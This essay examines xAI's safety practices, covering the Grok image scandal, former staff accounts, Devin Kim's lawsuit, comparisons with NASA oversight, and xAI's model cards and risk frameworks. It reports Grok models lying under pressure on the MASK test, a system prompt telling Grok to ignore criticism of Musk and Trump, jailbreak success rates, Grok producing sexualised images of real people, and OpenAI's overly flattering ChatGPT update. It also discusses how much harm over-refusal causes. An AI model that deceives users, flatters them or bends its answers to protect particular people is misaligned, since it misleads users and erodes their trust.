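Some tutors had been uneasy since the spring, when xAI asked the human data team to sign a waiver. In it, the company warned that their jobs would expose them to "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content", which might traumatise them. Siddiqui and colleagues at The Washington Post obtained a copy, and two former employees confirmed to them that they had received the waiver.

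Soon after Musk returned from Washington, the personnel department told the team to ask job candidates whether they would be comfortable with explicit material. Such a warning is considerate towards applicants, who can turn the job down, and may help the company if somebody later complains of psychological harm. People already on the team had less choice, because they had joined to shape how Grok answers questions, at a company whose stated purpose was to speed up scientific discovery. Some took the waiver as a sign that xAI would now accept any content that attracted users.

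Much of the material came from Project Rabbit, which xAI had set up to improve Grok's spoken conversation. Tutors transcribed recordings of users. One branch dealt with adult themes, and another, called Fluffy, was meant to teach Grok to talk to children. xAI paused the project in the spring of 2025, resumed it after Grok gained its "sexy" and "unhinged" modes, and ended it in August, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI faced internal controversy over ‘Project Rabbit’* (2025). One former employee called the work "audio porn". A manager told Siddiqui and colleagues that some of the recordings came from Teslas, whose occupants had lewd conversations with the car's chatbot. Several workers said they felt they were eavesdropping because the users did not seem to know anyone would listen.

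### How many tutors objected?

On 21 September 2025 Business Insider (2025) published the fullest account of this work, based on interviews with more than 30 current and former employees. Twelve of them had encountered sexually explicit material, including sexual material about children. According to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire* (2025), these were mostly user requests for such material, which Grok rarely produced.

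Tangermann reports in *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users* that one former worker quit over the amount of upsetting material. Storyboard18 reports that "some" left because of psychological strain, but none of the press summaries gives a number.

The share of the whole team that saw such things may be lower than 12 in 30, because reporters look for people with something to tell. The interviews were published nine days after xAI dismissed about 500 tutors, so some interviewees may have had a fresh grievance. Their accounts are still believable because they are consistent with the waiver and with the instructions xAI wrote for Ani, its flirtatious companion.

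A company that wants to keep illegal material out of its model needs someone to identify it, so the fact that workers see such material does not by itself show that the company is careless. xAI told its workers to flag such outputs and set them apart so they would not influence later training, which was probably the most useful thing a tutor could do about the problem. But Riana Pfefferkorn, who studies technology policy at Stanford University, told Business Insider that a company without a hard line has to deal with more grey areas.

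It is less clear what xAI did with the flagged material. American companies report suspected child abuse images to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a non-profit. Tangermann notes that the center received no reports from xAI for 2024, although OpenAI and Anthropic filed some. Grok could not make images for most of that year, so the absence of reports is weak evidence of what xAI did in 2025, when the tutors flagged the material.

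The resignations probably made xAI less likely to change course. Tutors are easy to replace, and Storyboard18 reports that the company sought recruits who had worked with adult content or did not mind labelling it. Each time a more tolerant person replaced someone who had left in disgust, the team had one fewer member likely to object.

### Warnings from X's safety staff

X's safety staff were better placed to raise an alarm because their job was to judge harmful posts. People who spoke to Siddiqui and colleagues said these staff warned managers about illegal sexual images in meetings and messages, but had trouble working out whom to tell at xAI.

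X and xAI had merged in March 2025, but combining their shareholdings would not by itself have shown moderators which engineer was responsible for image editing. xAI's habit of writing little down probably made this harder to find out, and its tiny safety team was concerned with other dangers. Possibly nobody at xAI was responsible for the problem X's staff were trying to report.

Nobody has published the warnings, so it isn't known who received them, what the managers replied, or how specific they were. A general warning such as "users could abuse this" is much easier to dismiss than one with twenty examples and a proposed rule, because it is true of nearly every feature on a social network.

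Whatever the warnings contained, X still added the image-editing tool in December. X and xAI responded only after the outcry in January, when X restricted the tool and xAI advertised for more safety staff, including a manager to handle police requests. The warnings may matter more to investigators, if the messages survive and show what managers knew before the launch.

Some of the resistance apparently came from Musk. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI in Crisis* cites an unnamed insider who said Musk was "really unhappy" about restrictions on explicit content, even as staff raised concerns. If the insider is right, X's safety teams were trying to persuade managers to do something Musk disliked.

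Three senior safety people announced in early December that they were leaving xAI, weeks before the flood of images began, so they can't have been reacting to it. They may have been reacting to earlier problems or to plans for the tool, but the timing alone doesn't establish either.

### What former employees told The Verge

In February 2026, two months after those departures, two former employees spoke anonymously to The Verge about safety at xAI for *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026). One, who had left earlier that year, said, "Safety is a dead org at xAI." He said many colleagues were disillusioned by the company's interest in sexual content and its disregard for safety. He partly attributed Grok's turn towards such content to xAI letting its safety team go. He said that little review of the models remained beyond basic filters for things like child abuse images. Many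 decisions about what to release took place in a group chat that included Musk and the whole company.

The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever" in the image model or the chatbot, and that Musk was trying to make Grok "more unhinged" because Musk saw safety as a kind of censorship. He said engineers released their changes to the public immediately, and that for a long time no human reviewed them. He also said staff survived by "shutting up and doing what Elon wants."

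"Zero safety" can't be literally true, since the other man mentioned filters and X had just blocked most requests for bikini images. "Dead org" is a more plausible description of the safety team, which didn't appear on the chart of the reorganised company that Musk published that week. Musk responded to such criticism by saying that safety is everyone's job.

The second man was giving his own interpretation of Musk's motives and did not claim to have heard it from Musk. But it fits Musk's public complaints about "woke" chatbots, and Musk could accept part of it without embarrassment. Musk set up xAI as what he called a safer alternative to OpenAI, on the theory that an AI should seek the truth. If so, training a chatbot to avoid offensive subjects could teach it to be dishonest, which he might consider the greater danger. This reasoning is much harder to apply to a tool that undresses people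 in photographs, because the resulting images don't help anyone learn the truth.

Futurism (*Safety Last*) and The Decoder (*xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*), among other news sites, picked up the interviews within days, but they quoted the same two men. The accounts also leave unclear how the safety team ended. Field's source said xAI had let the team go, while The Washington Post had reported that three senior people announced their own departures, and both could have happened.

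People were also leaving for reasons other than safety. Both men complained that xAI was only catching up with OpenAI and other rivals. "If something hasn't been done before we're not going to do it," said the second. Those who gave reasons under their own names did not mention safety. Vahid Kazemi wrote that all the AI labs were building the same thing and that it was boring. Another former employee wanted to speed up science, and a third was starting a company to improve how AI systems learn. People leaving xAI that month had also just received SpaceX shares, which gave them a reason to be polite about the company.

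Musk also attributed some of the departures to his reorganisation, so it would be wrong to call them a mass protest over Grok. The public got its inside account of xAI's safety work from the interviews, and the two men who gave them risked little because they had already left.

### Devin Kim's lawsuit

Devin Kim, an engineer, is the only former staff member known to have sued xAI over Grok's safety. He filed the case in a California state court on 9 June 2026, three days before SpaceX's shares began trading. His account appears in *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), written by Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, a law firm that has also represented former Twitter staff in a severance case. The complaint's claims remain allegations until a court rules.

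Kim had worked at Amazon and at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, before he joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees. He reported directly to Musk, did not object to long hours, and lived in the office for his first four months. He built Starfleet Academy, the software that AI tutors used for their work, and later Nebula, which researchers used to study how their models behaved. In December 2024 xAI promoted him to lead its research tools, and co-founder Jimmy Ba became his manager.

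He says he chose xAI over its competitors largely because of its stated commitment to safety. He asked to discuss it with both Guodong Zhang, another co-founder, and Dan Hendrycks, the company's safety adviser, before accepting the job. By his account, he then spent nine months telling his superiors that xAI was not living up to that commitment.

| Date | What Kim says he raised | With whom |
|---|---|---|
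| December 2024 | Too few resources for safety, after the release of Grok's image generator | Hendrycks and Ba |
| January 2025 | Grok could give usable advice on making bombs or biological weapons | Hendrycks and Ba |
| From June 2025 | Early results of a study of Grok's political and racial bias | Ba |
| July 2025 | The weapons risk again, with a proposal for tougher tests and training to refuse | Keiran Paster, who led a research team |
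| August 2025 | A written report that Grok treated some racial groups worse than others | The legal department, Zhang, Ba and a member of the safety team |
| August and September 2025 | Presentations of the findings | The safety team, the head of legal, and later Musk |

After the Hitler posts, Kim moved to the safety team full time. He disputes xAI's explanation that old instructions had returned by accident and caused the posts. He blames clumsy instructions that xAI wrote to counter a suspected bias in its models, and says it should have retrained the models instead. The two explanations overlap, because someone must have written the old instructions on purpose.

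Kim complained about thin resources just after the image generator came out, but the specific dangers he lists are weapons and discrimination. None of his warnings mentions undressing people in photographs, so his lawyers exaggerate when they call the warnings "remarkably prescient" in view of the sexual images that followed.

#### The dismissal

On Friday 12 September 2025, Kim updated Musk on the bias study. Kim and Hendrycks planned to demonstrate their work to xAI's leaders the following week. On Monday evening, Ba took Kim from his desk to an interview room downstairs and told him that the safety project was "not working out" and that they should part ways.

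Kim called Hendrycks from the meeting, and Hendrycks objected that there was no basis for firing Kim. Ba had Kim end the call, told him he was fired, and left. An HR officer took Kim's laptop, cut off his access and walked him out of the building. Later that night, Hendrycks called Kim to say that he had argued with Ba again and that Ba kept changing his reasons. Kim wrote to Musk, asking to return and continue his safety work, but Musk did not reply.

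xAI dismissed hundreds of tutors the same Friday that Kim met Musk, and it could argue that he was simply caught up in a wider reorganisation. But he had moved to the safety team two months earlier, and by his account Ba gave the project as the reason. If Ba really did offer several explanations in one night, that would help Kim, since employers who dismiss someone for a good reason can usually remember what it was.

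#### What Kim says Ba told him

Kim attributes these remarks and views to Ba:

- In autumn 2024, Ba said that "AI will kill us all anyway" and that he wanted to create a superintelligence as fast as possible.
- When Kim, Hendrycks and others asked for stronger safeguards, he told them that "AI safety is useless".
- When Kim suggested that Grok might help somebody develop anthrax, Ba indicated that this was not a concern.
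- In August 2025, he indicated that he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed badly.

The last remark is part of the most serious allegation in the complaint. Kim says that Ba misrepresented parts of Grok Code 1, a programming model, to avoid tests required by European law, and that Musk eventually had to intervene. The complaint does not specify which parts Ba misrepresented or what Musk did.

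"AI will kill us all anyway" could have been a joke. Gloomy humour is common among people who build AI, and one sentence without context is weak evidence. The remark about unsafe models would be harder to dismiss if Ba made it during an argument about whether to test a model.

Nolan (2026) writes in *X-odus* that Ba led both research and safety at xAI. If Kim's account is also right, the co-founder responsible for safety thought it was useless. Ba thanked Musk when he left in February 2026 and now teaches at the University of Toronto, according to Mint's *Former xAI engineer claims he was fired for raising safety concerns*.

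#### How strong is the case?

California protects employees who report something they reasonably believe to be illegal, so Kim does not have to prove that Grok broke any law. If he shows that his reports contributed to his dismissal, xAI must present clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway.

The laws Kim cites could weaken his case. One is a federal statute on explosives and weapons, which he reads as covering information given to someone the company knew, or had reason to know, was planning violence. xAI can reply that it knows nothing about most of Grok's users. He also cites a passage of California's government code under which AI should not discriminate, but it is worded more as a principle than a prohibition. A judge might accept that an engineer could reasonably believe xAI was breaking the law, or might decide that Kim was arguing about how to build a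 good product.

Much of Kim's story can be checked. If his August report and his message to Musk exist, both should be easy to produce, and several of the people he names could testify. Hendrycks would be the most important witness because he was on the phone during the dismissal. But he is not neutral, because he co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that had named Kim as its president the week before the lawsuit. Kim also wants money, including compensation for shares. He says xAI fired him partly to avoid giving him those shares.

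xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the case, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* also noted that neither had formally commented. Ba does not seem to have replied in public, and there had been no report of a ruling or a settlement by early December 2026. So far the lawsuit has put names and dates to complaints that were previously almost all anonymous, but it has brought Kim no known compensation.

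### Did Musk want safety testing?

Field's second source in The Verge blamed Musk for the lack of safety, but Kim says in the complaint that Musk expected xAI to obey the law and test its models properly, and that Ba ignored him. According to Kim, Musk complained in their meeting that Friday that he had asked Ba to name a single rubric, or scoring guide, that xAI used to evaluate its models, and that Ba couldn't.

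The two accounts may be about different kinds of safety. Musk could have wanted tests for biological weapons and compliance with European rules while regarding limits on rude or sexual content as censorship. He also had his own reasons to welcome a study of Grok's political bias, which he had been complaining about in public for months. Even Kim says Musk's stated goal was for the models to reject anything he considered "woke".

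Legal tactics may also have shaped the account. If Musk wanted testing and Ba was defying him, then each of Kim's complaints threatened to expose Ba, which gives Ba a motive to get rid of Kim. It also makes Kim look like a loyal employee carrying out the chief executive's wishes. This doesn't mean the account is false, but Kim's lawyers would have had good reason to emphasise it.

If Kim is right, Musk still comes out rather badly. He knew by 12 September that Ba could not explain how xAI evaluated its models. Three days later Ba dismissed the man who had been reporting to Musk on the problem, and Musk ignored the man's message. Ba kept his job for another five months. Musk acts quickly when an engineer wastes chips or a robot arm is out of line, so he seems to have cared less about evaluating models.

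### Those who defended xAI or said nothing

Like the tutors who called the Hitler posts normal, co-founder Igor Babuschkin defended the company. In February 2025, when Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore criticism of Musk and Trump, he blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", Fortune (2025) reported. He added that the employee had thought the change would help. Babuschkin had also worked at OpenAI. His defence let xAI treat the matter as one newcomer's mistake, but a similar incident followed in May.

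Most of xAI's staff have said nothing in public about any of the scandals, and no open letter from them has come to light. Many worked on data centres or programming tools and may have thought that Grok's posts had little to do with them. Others no doubt agreed with Musk that the press was exaggerating. Some were afraid to speak, and even former employees asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. Anyone thinking of organising a protest also knew that SpaceX had fired nine people over an open letter in 2022.

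Employees who stayed quiet protected their jobs and shares, but their silence made those who objected look more isolated than they may have been. Kim, who had once reported directly to Musk, thought Grok's biases were such a sensitive subject that he wanted Paster's support before studying them.

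## Can a company that puts speed first do careful safety work?

Musk thinks a company that puts speed first can do careful safety work without a safety department. When former employees complained in February 2026 that xAI had no safety team left, he replied on X that safety was everyone's job, not the job of "some fake department with no power" whose purpose was to calm outsiders. He wrote that Tesla and SpaceX had no safety teams either, and that they made the safest cars and rockets.

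### The case for Musk's view

The claim about Tesla and SpaceX is wrong if taken literally. In Musk's own story about the fibreglass mats, he asked Tesla's battery safety team what the mats were for. SpaceX for years had a vice-president for flight reliability, Hans Koenigsmann, who led its investigations into failed launches. Musk probably means that neither company lets a separate department take responsibility for safety away from the engineers who design the parts.

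Engineers who expect somebody else to catch their mistakes have less reason to look for them, and a department that first sees a product a week before launch can do little except document it. xAI's old safety team may be an example. Norman Mu, who led it, wrote when he left that it had produced the company's first risk framework, model cards (reports on how a model performed in tests) and rounds of safety training. This work was useful, but it did not keep the image tool off X. The team was also tiny. Siddiqui and colleagues reported that OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people doing similar work.

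Musk's companies also learn by releasing products early and fixing them quickly. xAI made this an official safety method in its December 2025 risk framework (xAI, 2025). Grok answers people publicly on X, and xAI watches what happens and responds. The company wrote that this helped it identify risks faster.

The best example came in August 2026, after the launch of Grok 4.6. LatchBio, a biology software company, tested whether the model would refuse disguised requests for dangerous biology while still helping with routine research. *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards* reported that the version then in use had the best combined score of any model LatchBio had tested, and was significantly better than the versions it had tried earlier. Outside specialists had tested a public model and xAI had improved it, and an extra month of internal testing might not have achieved as much.

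Caution also harms people. SpaceXAI argues that a model which refuses ordinary biological work makes it harder for doctors and monitoring programmes to detect outbreaks, and considers this as serious as the risk of helping someone misuse biology. That comparison understates the risk of misuse, because a researcher whom Grok refuses can usually look elsewhere, while nobody can recall a pathogen once it is released. But a company that counts only the harm from answering will build a model that refuses too much.

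Fixing faults quickly is enough only if somebody notices them and the fix undoes the damage. xAI pointed out in the same framework that most people use AI in private, where outsiders cannot report abuse as they do on a social network. X restricted its image tool within weeks, but that could not help a woman whose altered photograph strangers had already saved.

### SpaceX's record

SpaceX's very good record with its Falcon 9 rocket is evidence that a hurried company can make a safe product. By the end of 2025, the Falcon 9 had flown more than 500 times and lost its main cargo three times: in flight in 2015, on the launch pad in 2016, and in 2024, when it left a batch of Starlink satellites in too low an orbit. The company had carried astronauts since May 2020 without losing one.

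Part of the explanation is that NASA also checked SpaceX's work. After the 2015 failure, SpaceX concluded that a strut in the upper stage had broken at about a fifth of the load it should have carried, and blamed a faulty part. A separate team from NASA, whose cargo was on board, blamed a design error. It found that SpaceX had used an industrial-grade part in a critical place without testing it enough and had disregarded the manufacturer's advice on safety margins. An engineer can learn more from NASA's explanation than from SpaceX's.

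NASA was even stricter about flying astronauts. It hired SpaceX in 2014 to fly them by 2017, and required that the risk of crew deaths be no more than about 1 in 270 per mission. NASA's engineers reviewed the design and the tests. In April 2019, a Dragon capsule exploded on the ground during a test of its escape engines. SpaceX traced the explosion to a leaking valve, replaced the valves with a simpler seal, and in January 2020 demonstrated an escape in flight with nobody aboard. The first crew flew that May, about three years late. SpaceX did the engineering, but Musk could not launch the crew without approval from NASA, which he did not control.

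NASA's oversight allowed for Musk's habit of questioning requirements. SpaceX wanted to fuel the rocket with the astronauts already on board, although some of NASA's advisers thought this dangerous and the 2016 explosion had happened during fuelling. In 2018 NASA agreed, on condition that SpaceX first demonstrate the procedure five times. Questioning requirements, the first step of the five-step method, ought to work this way, with the questioner answering to someone who understands the requirement, can refuse to drop it, and says what evidence would be enough.

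Where outsiders had less control, SpaceX took more risks. In December 2020 it launched a Starship prototype before the aviation regulator had accepted its calculations of how far an explosion's blast might reach. Nobody was hurt, but the regulator ordered the company to review its safety culture. NASA's safety checks were for astronauts and did not cover technicians at the Hawthorne site, where an engine test left one in a coma. Employees told Reuters that senior managers had been warned repeatedly about rushing the engine.

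Tesla is the closer comparison to xAI. American carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, and the regulator can order a recall later. Tesla's cars have done very well in independent crash tests. Its driver-assistance software, which it updates over the internet as xAI updates Grok, has a more disputed record. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to make the software check more strictly that drivers were paying attention.

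### Who plays NASA's part for a chatbot?

xAI wrote in its December 2025 framework that managing the risks of AI is different from aerospace engineering, because a developer can't foresee everything the public will do with a model. Musk made his comparison with rockets less than two months later. NASA could put a number on the chance that a capsule would bring a few people home alive, but a chatbot has to cope with whatever millions of strangers type into it.

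Some laws apply before a model's release, but they let the developer judge the risk. California requires large AI companies to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The European Union has a code of practice with similar aims. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers, including xAI, that have published such policies. These developers set their own limits and decide whether they have met them.

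NASA stopped Dragon from flying before anyone was hurt, but other authorities step in after the harm. Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations of X once the sexualised images had spread. On 1 December 2026 New Mexico sued Musk personally, along with xAI, X and SpaceX. According to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026), the state alleges that Grok made sexual images of real children living there and that the companies ignored years of warnings. No court has yet tested these allegations. A large enough penalty could make the company more careful next time.

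### How a deadline changes what people notice

The best-known research on how deadlines damage safety is also about NASA, because it lost two shuttles. Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after rubber O-rings in a booster failed to seal a joint in cold weather. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's documents, testimony to the official inquiry, and interviews for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

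Engineers had first found damage to an O-ring in 1981, on the second shuttle flight, although the design did not allow for any. They studied it, decided that a backup ring would hold, and kept flying. When worse damage turned up, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted rather than with the original design. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She found that managers had mostly followed the rules, rather than knowingly gambling with the crew's lives to keep to the schedule, as many people had assumed. Schedule pressure had made "fly and keep studying it" the normal response to bad news years earlier. When engineers at the booster's manufacturer advised against launching in the cold, managers wanted proof that it was unsafe, and the engineers did not have enough evidence.

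Vaughan studied a single case, chosen because it ended in disaster. Other teams may have accepted similar anomalies for years without harm. But the pattern fits xAI, which had known for months that Grok would undress people in photographs and still made the feature easier to use. In one respect xAI was in a worse position than NASA, whose engineers at least had a written design to compare anomalies with.

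The shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, again killing seven, because a piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, also found direct schedule pressure. NASA had set 19 February 2004 as the date for a milestone in building the space station, and managers received a screensaver that counted down to it. During the flight, engineers wanted pictures of the wing taken in orbit, but managers refused.

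The board recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the technical requirements and decide on every exception to them. Headquarters would pay for it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the schedule or the budget.

Musk mocks safety departments that have no power, and the board also objected to a safety office that can only give advice. He would abolish such an office, whereas the board wanted to give it the power to stop a launch.

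The board based its advice on an accident investigation, not on a comparison of organisations with and without such an authority. NASA flew the shuttle 22 more times without losing anyone, but this is weak evidence that the advice works. Two of the first 113 flights had been lost, and at that rate NASA had about a two-in-three chance of completing the next 22 safely even if it changed nothing.

### Tired people and silent people

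Studies of fatigue usually count mistakes, and hospitals have good records of them. Christopher Landrigan and colleagues (2004), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared two schedules for junior doctors in intensive care at a Boston hospital. The doctors made serious errors 36 per cent more often on the traditional schedule, with shifts of 24 hours or more, than on the one with shorter shifts.

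A larger trial that Landrigan helped to lead, published in 2020, found the opposite. In children's intensive care units at six hospitals, doctors made more serious errors on the shorter shifts. But they also had more patients each, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for that. Shorter hours do little good if nobody takes over the remaining work, so a safety team of two or three at xAI would not have become much more effective by working less.

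Programmers are a closer match than doctors. In *Need for Sleep* (2018), Davide Fucci and colleagues gave 45 computing students a programming task. The 23 who had stayed awake the night before produced work of about half the quality of the other students' work. The students were beginners working alone, whereas an experienced engineer has automated tests and colleagues to review the code. But the study tested only one night without sleep, and at least one xAI engineer has boasted of going 36 hours without it.

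A tired engineer's mistake is less dangerous if a colleague notices and mentions it. In the 1990s, Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School examined medication errors in eight hospital units, expecting the best-run units to have the fewest. Those units had the most recorded errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to report them. A workplace where people report few mistakes can therefore look safer than it is.

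In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), Edmondson surveyed 51 teams at an office-furniture manufacturer. Teams whose members felt safe admitting mistakes or asking awkward questions learned more from their errors, and observers rated their work more highly. Success may also make people feel safe, so the survey can't establish which came first. Silence is probably more likely at xAI than at a furniture manufacturer, because speaking up at xAI could cost someone a fortune in shares and, by one former employee's account, people survived there by "shutting up".

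xAI has a partial answer to this. Under the December 2025 framework, employees could report anonymously that the company was breaking its own safety rules, with protection from retaliation. How many have done so is unknown. Devin Kim alleges that xAI fired him three days after he raised his safety findings with Musk, and colleagues who believe him may not put much faith in a promise of protection.

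### Hours, deadlines or fear?

Long hours are easier to combine with safety work than the other main parts of Musk's style. A second person can check changes made late at night, and a company can forbid risky updates when nobody will be awake to watch the result. Long hours can also help when a fault needs immediate repair after a release.

Deadlines are more of a problem, because testing comes last and every earlier delay cuts into the time left for it. But a company can set ambitious dates and still miss them for a good reason. SpaceX always had a target date for Dragon's first crewed flight, and the flight slipped by three years.

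Fear of dismissal does the most damage to safety work. A company can add a second reviewer when staff are tired, or release less when a deadline is tight, but it can't fix a fault that nobody dares to report. Fear also weakens the remedy the Columbia board proposed, because the power to hold back a launch is of little use to employees if the chief executive can immediately fire them for using it.

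Making people feel safe speaking up would not have been enough, though. Safety staff at X warned managers about the image tool, and engineers objected the night before Challenger's launch, but neither group had someone with the authority to act on what they said. At Dragon's launches, someone at NASA had that authority. xAI would have to create the position itself, and Musk would have to let one of his own employees overrule him.

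### A release with ten days to go

The choices are easier to see in an example. All its numbers are invented.

A hypothetical AI company plans to launch a new model in 10 days, but a full safety evaluation takes 15. Eight of those days are for testing the model's written answers for help with weapons and fixing the problems found, and seven are for doing the same with its image tool. The product will earn $2 million a day, including $0.8 million from images. There is a 10 per cent chance that the image tool has a serious fault, which the full evaluation would catch. If the fault reached the public, it would cost the company $200 million.

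The company could delay the whole launch by five days. It could launch on time after two days of image tests, which would not be enough to find the fault. It could launch the text model on time and add images five days later. Or it could have started testing earlier, on a nearly finished version. Repeating some tests on the final version would add three days of work at $100,000 a day, so testing would have had to begin eight days ago.

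| Choice | Lost sales or extra testing | Average cost of a scandal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay everything by five days | $10 million | none | $10 million |
| Cut the image tests | none | $20 million | $20 million |
| Release text now, images five days later | $4 million | none | $4 million |
| Start testing eight days earlier | $0.3 million | none | $0.3 million |

Starting early is by far the cheapest option, but it's too late for this launch. A partial release is the best remaining choice. Cutting the tests is the worst, even though it will look like the right decision nine times out of ten. A manager who has got away with it several times may conclude that the real risk is 2 per cent rather than 10, an example of what Vaughan calls the normalisation of deviance. At 2 per cent, cutting the tests costs $4 million on average, less than half as much as a delay.

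The sum also leaves out the harm to people in the pictures, who get no say in the decision. The $200 million covers only the company's fines, repairs and lost customers.

xAI has used versions of the two cheaper choices. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) records that it tested that model's dangerous abilities on a nearly finished version, and its resistance to misuse and tendency to lie on the final one. When it launched Grok 4.6 to programmers and businesses in August 2026, it held the model back from its consumer apps and from X until an unspecified later date. It did not give safety as the reason, but the effect was to keep a new model away from its largest and least predictable audience for a while.

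Early testing is harder when the model keeps changing. IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026) reported that Musk announced on 28 June that staff at the two companies were trying Grok 4.5 and that further training was still improving it. PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026) reported that the public would get it on 9 July, which left at most 11 days to test the final version. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), which contains the safety results, is dated 14 July, five days after the planned launch. The company may have finished the tests before the launch and written them up later, but customers could not have read the results before they started using the model.

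### What xAI has done since January 2026

After the image scandal, xAI advertised for more safety staff. One advertisement, *Manager, Safety Operations*, was for a job at its office in Bastrop, Texas, with shifts from Tuesday to Saturday or from Sunday to Thursday. Managers on both shifts would cover every day of the week, which matters because xAI's chatbot once praised Hitler overnight. The advertisement has since closed, and xAI has not said how many safety staff it now employs.

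It has become much more open about its tests. Having released Grok 4 without a safety report in July 2025, it now publishes a model card for each major model. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, explains that it trained the model on examples of reasoning about what to refuse, then on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests so that it would learn the difference. The cards for the two summer models are longer and include unflattering results:

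| How often the model gave a bad answer | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests using common tricks to get round its limits | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| StrongREJECT, a public set of such tricks | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Harmful requests in six languages | 1.10% | 0.93% |
| Conversations about self-harm | 0.50% | 0.84% |
| Lying under pressure | 0.67% | 1.90% |
| Requests for sexual material about children | 0.00% | 0.00% |

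The rates are low, and the company reported the three that rose, which it would have left out if it cared only about looking good. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) adds that it gave unnamed outside evaluators an unrestricted version of the model and that they confirmed the company's hacking results. Five days after the launch, the company corrected several scores, including those for self-harm, lying and hacking requests. Publishing corrections is good practice, but these suggest that the company had not properly checked some of its safety results by launch day.

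Most of these tests are the company's own. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports the company's claim that Grok 4.7 set records for blocking dangerous biology and hacking requests. LatchBio runs the biology test, but SpaceXAI wrote the hacking test itself, so a record on that test is weaker evidence.

xAI's written conditions for releasing a model have become broader and harder to check. In the December 2025 framework, the company set two numerical limits. A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lie in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test that pressures a model to say something it "knows" to be false. In the current framework, xAI (2026) calls its evaluations "a precondition for release" and promises to release a model only if the risks are acceptable. But it gives no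 numbers, and does not specify who makes the release decision in the passage that covers it. In the Grok 4.5 card, the company treats the MASK result as an indicator rather than a pass-or-fail limit.

SpaceXAI then writes in the Grok 4.6 card that the model scored below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous knowledge. An outsider can't confirm that without knowing the thresholds. With its safeguards off, Grok 4.6 scored 67 per cent on a test of such knowledge that covers practical problems in virus laboratories. In the 2025 study, co-written by Dan Hendrycks, that introduced the test, expert virologists averaged about 22 per cent on questions in their own fields. SpaceXAI may have good reasons to think that such a model gives a trained person little extra help, but the score alone does not support that conclusion.

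The framework also promises a full risk assessment only once a year, with smaller evaluations after changes such as the release of an updated model. If xAI releases a new model every month, as Musk wants, most releases will get only a smaller evaluation.

The biggest gap is in what the gate covers. The current framework concentrates on weapons, hacking, loss of control over an AI, and harmful manipulation. xAI can add other risks, but these four don't include undressing real people in photographs. Grok 4.5 and 4.6 produce only text, so their perfect scores on child safety don't show how the image tool behaves. Testing each new model also wouldn't catch a careless edit to an old model's system prompt, which is how Grok came to talk about "white genocide". xAI's best-documented safeguards are worth building, but they are designed for disasters that have not happened yet and don't address the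 causes of its three known scandals.

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates technology for families, also found that Grok's Kids Mode did not work. Its head of AI assessments, Robbie Torney, said that responding to illegal images by putting the image tool behind a paywall, instead of removing it, was a business model rather than an oversight. Five days later, X went beyond the paywall and restricted the edits themselves.

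xAI is not publicly known to have delayed any release for safety. It has missed several of Musk's dates for other reasons. The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite* quotes his explanation that the software rewrite and a clean-up of the training data had held up Grok 4.8. He planned to give it to some users and "see how it goes". A safety delay could have happened without anyone announcing it, especially in a company that likes to seem fast. But Musk talks freely about his delays, and stopping a launch for safety would be the best possible answer to his critics.

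### Gates that failed and gates that held

xAI's own gate failed within a week of its publication. On 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) issued an earlier version of its risk framework, with the same limit on lying. Six days later it published the card for Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model. As *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out, the model had lied in 71.9 per cent of the cases on MASK, when the limit was 50. xAI released it anyway. It argued that the model was less capable than Grok 4 and that people would use it for programming, not as a general assistant.

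That is a reasonable argument for an exception. But xAI wanted to release the model, granted itself the exception, and did not openly acknowledge that it had broken its rule. Under the Columbia board's proposal, xAI would have had to persuade someone with no stake in the release date.

Other companies whose staff work very long hours also have safety checks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable and who is responsible for managing it. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced the third and current version of Google DeepMind's framework, which covers a wider range of risks than before.

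These gates can also fail. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT and made it excessively flattering. Some of its expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its measurements looked good and users in a trial had liked it. The company withdrew the update within days, admitted that launching it had been the wrong decision, and said it would treat such problems as grounds for stopping future launches.

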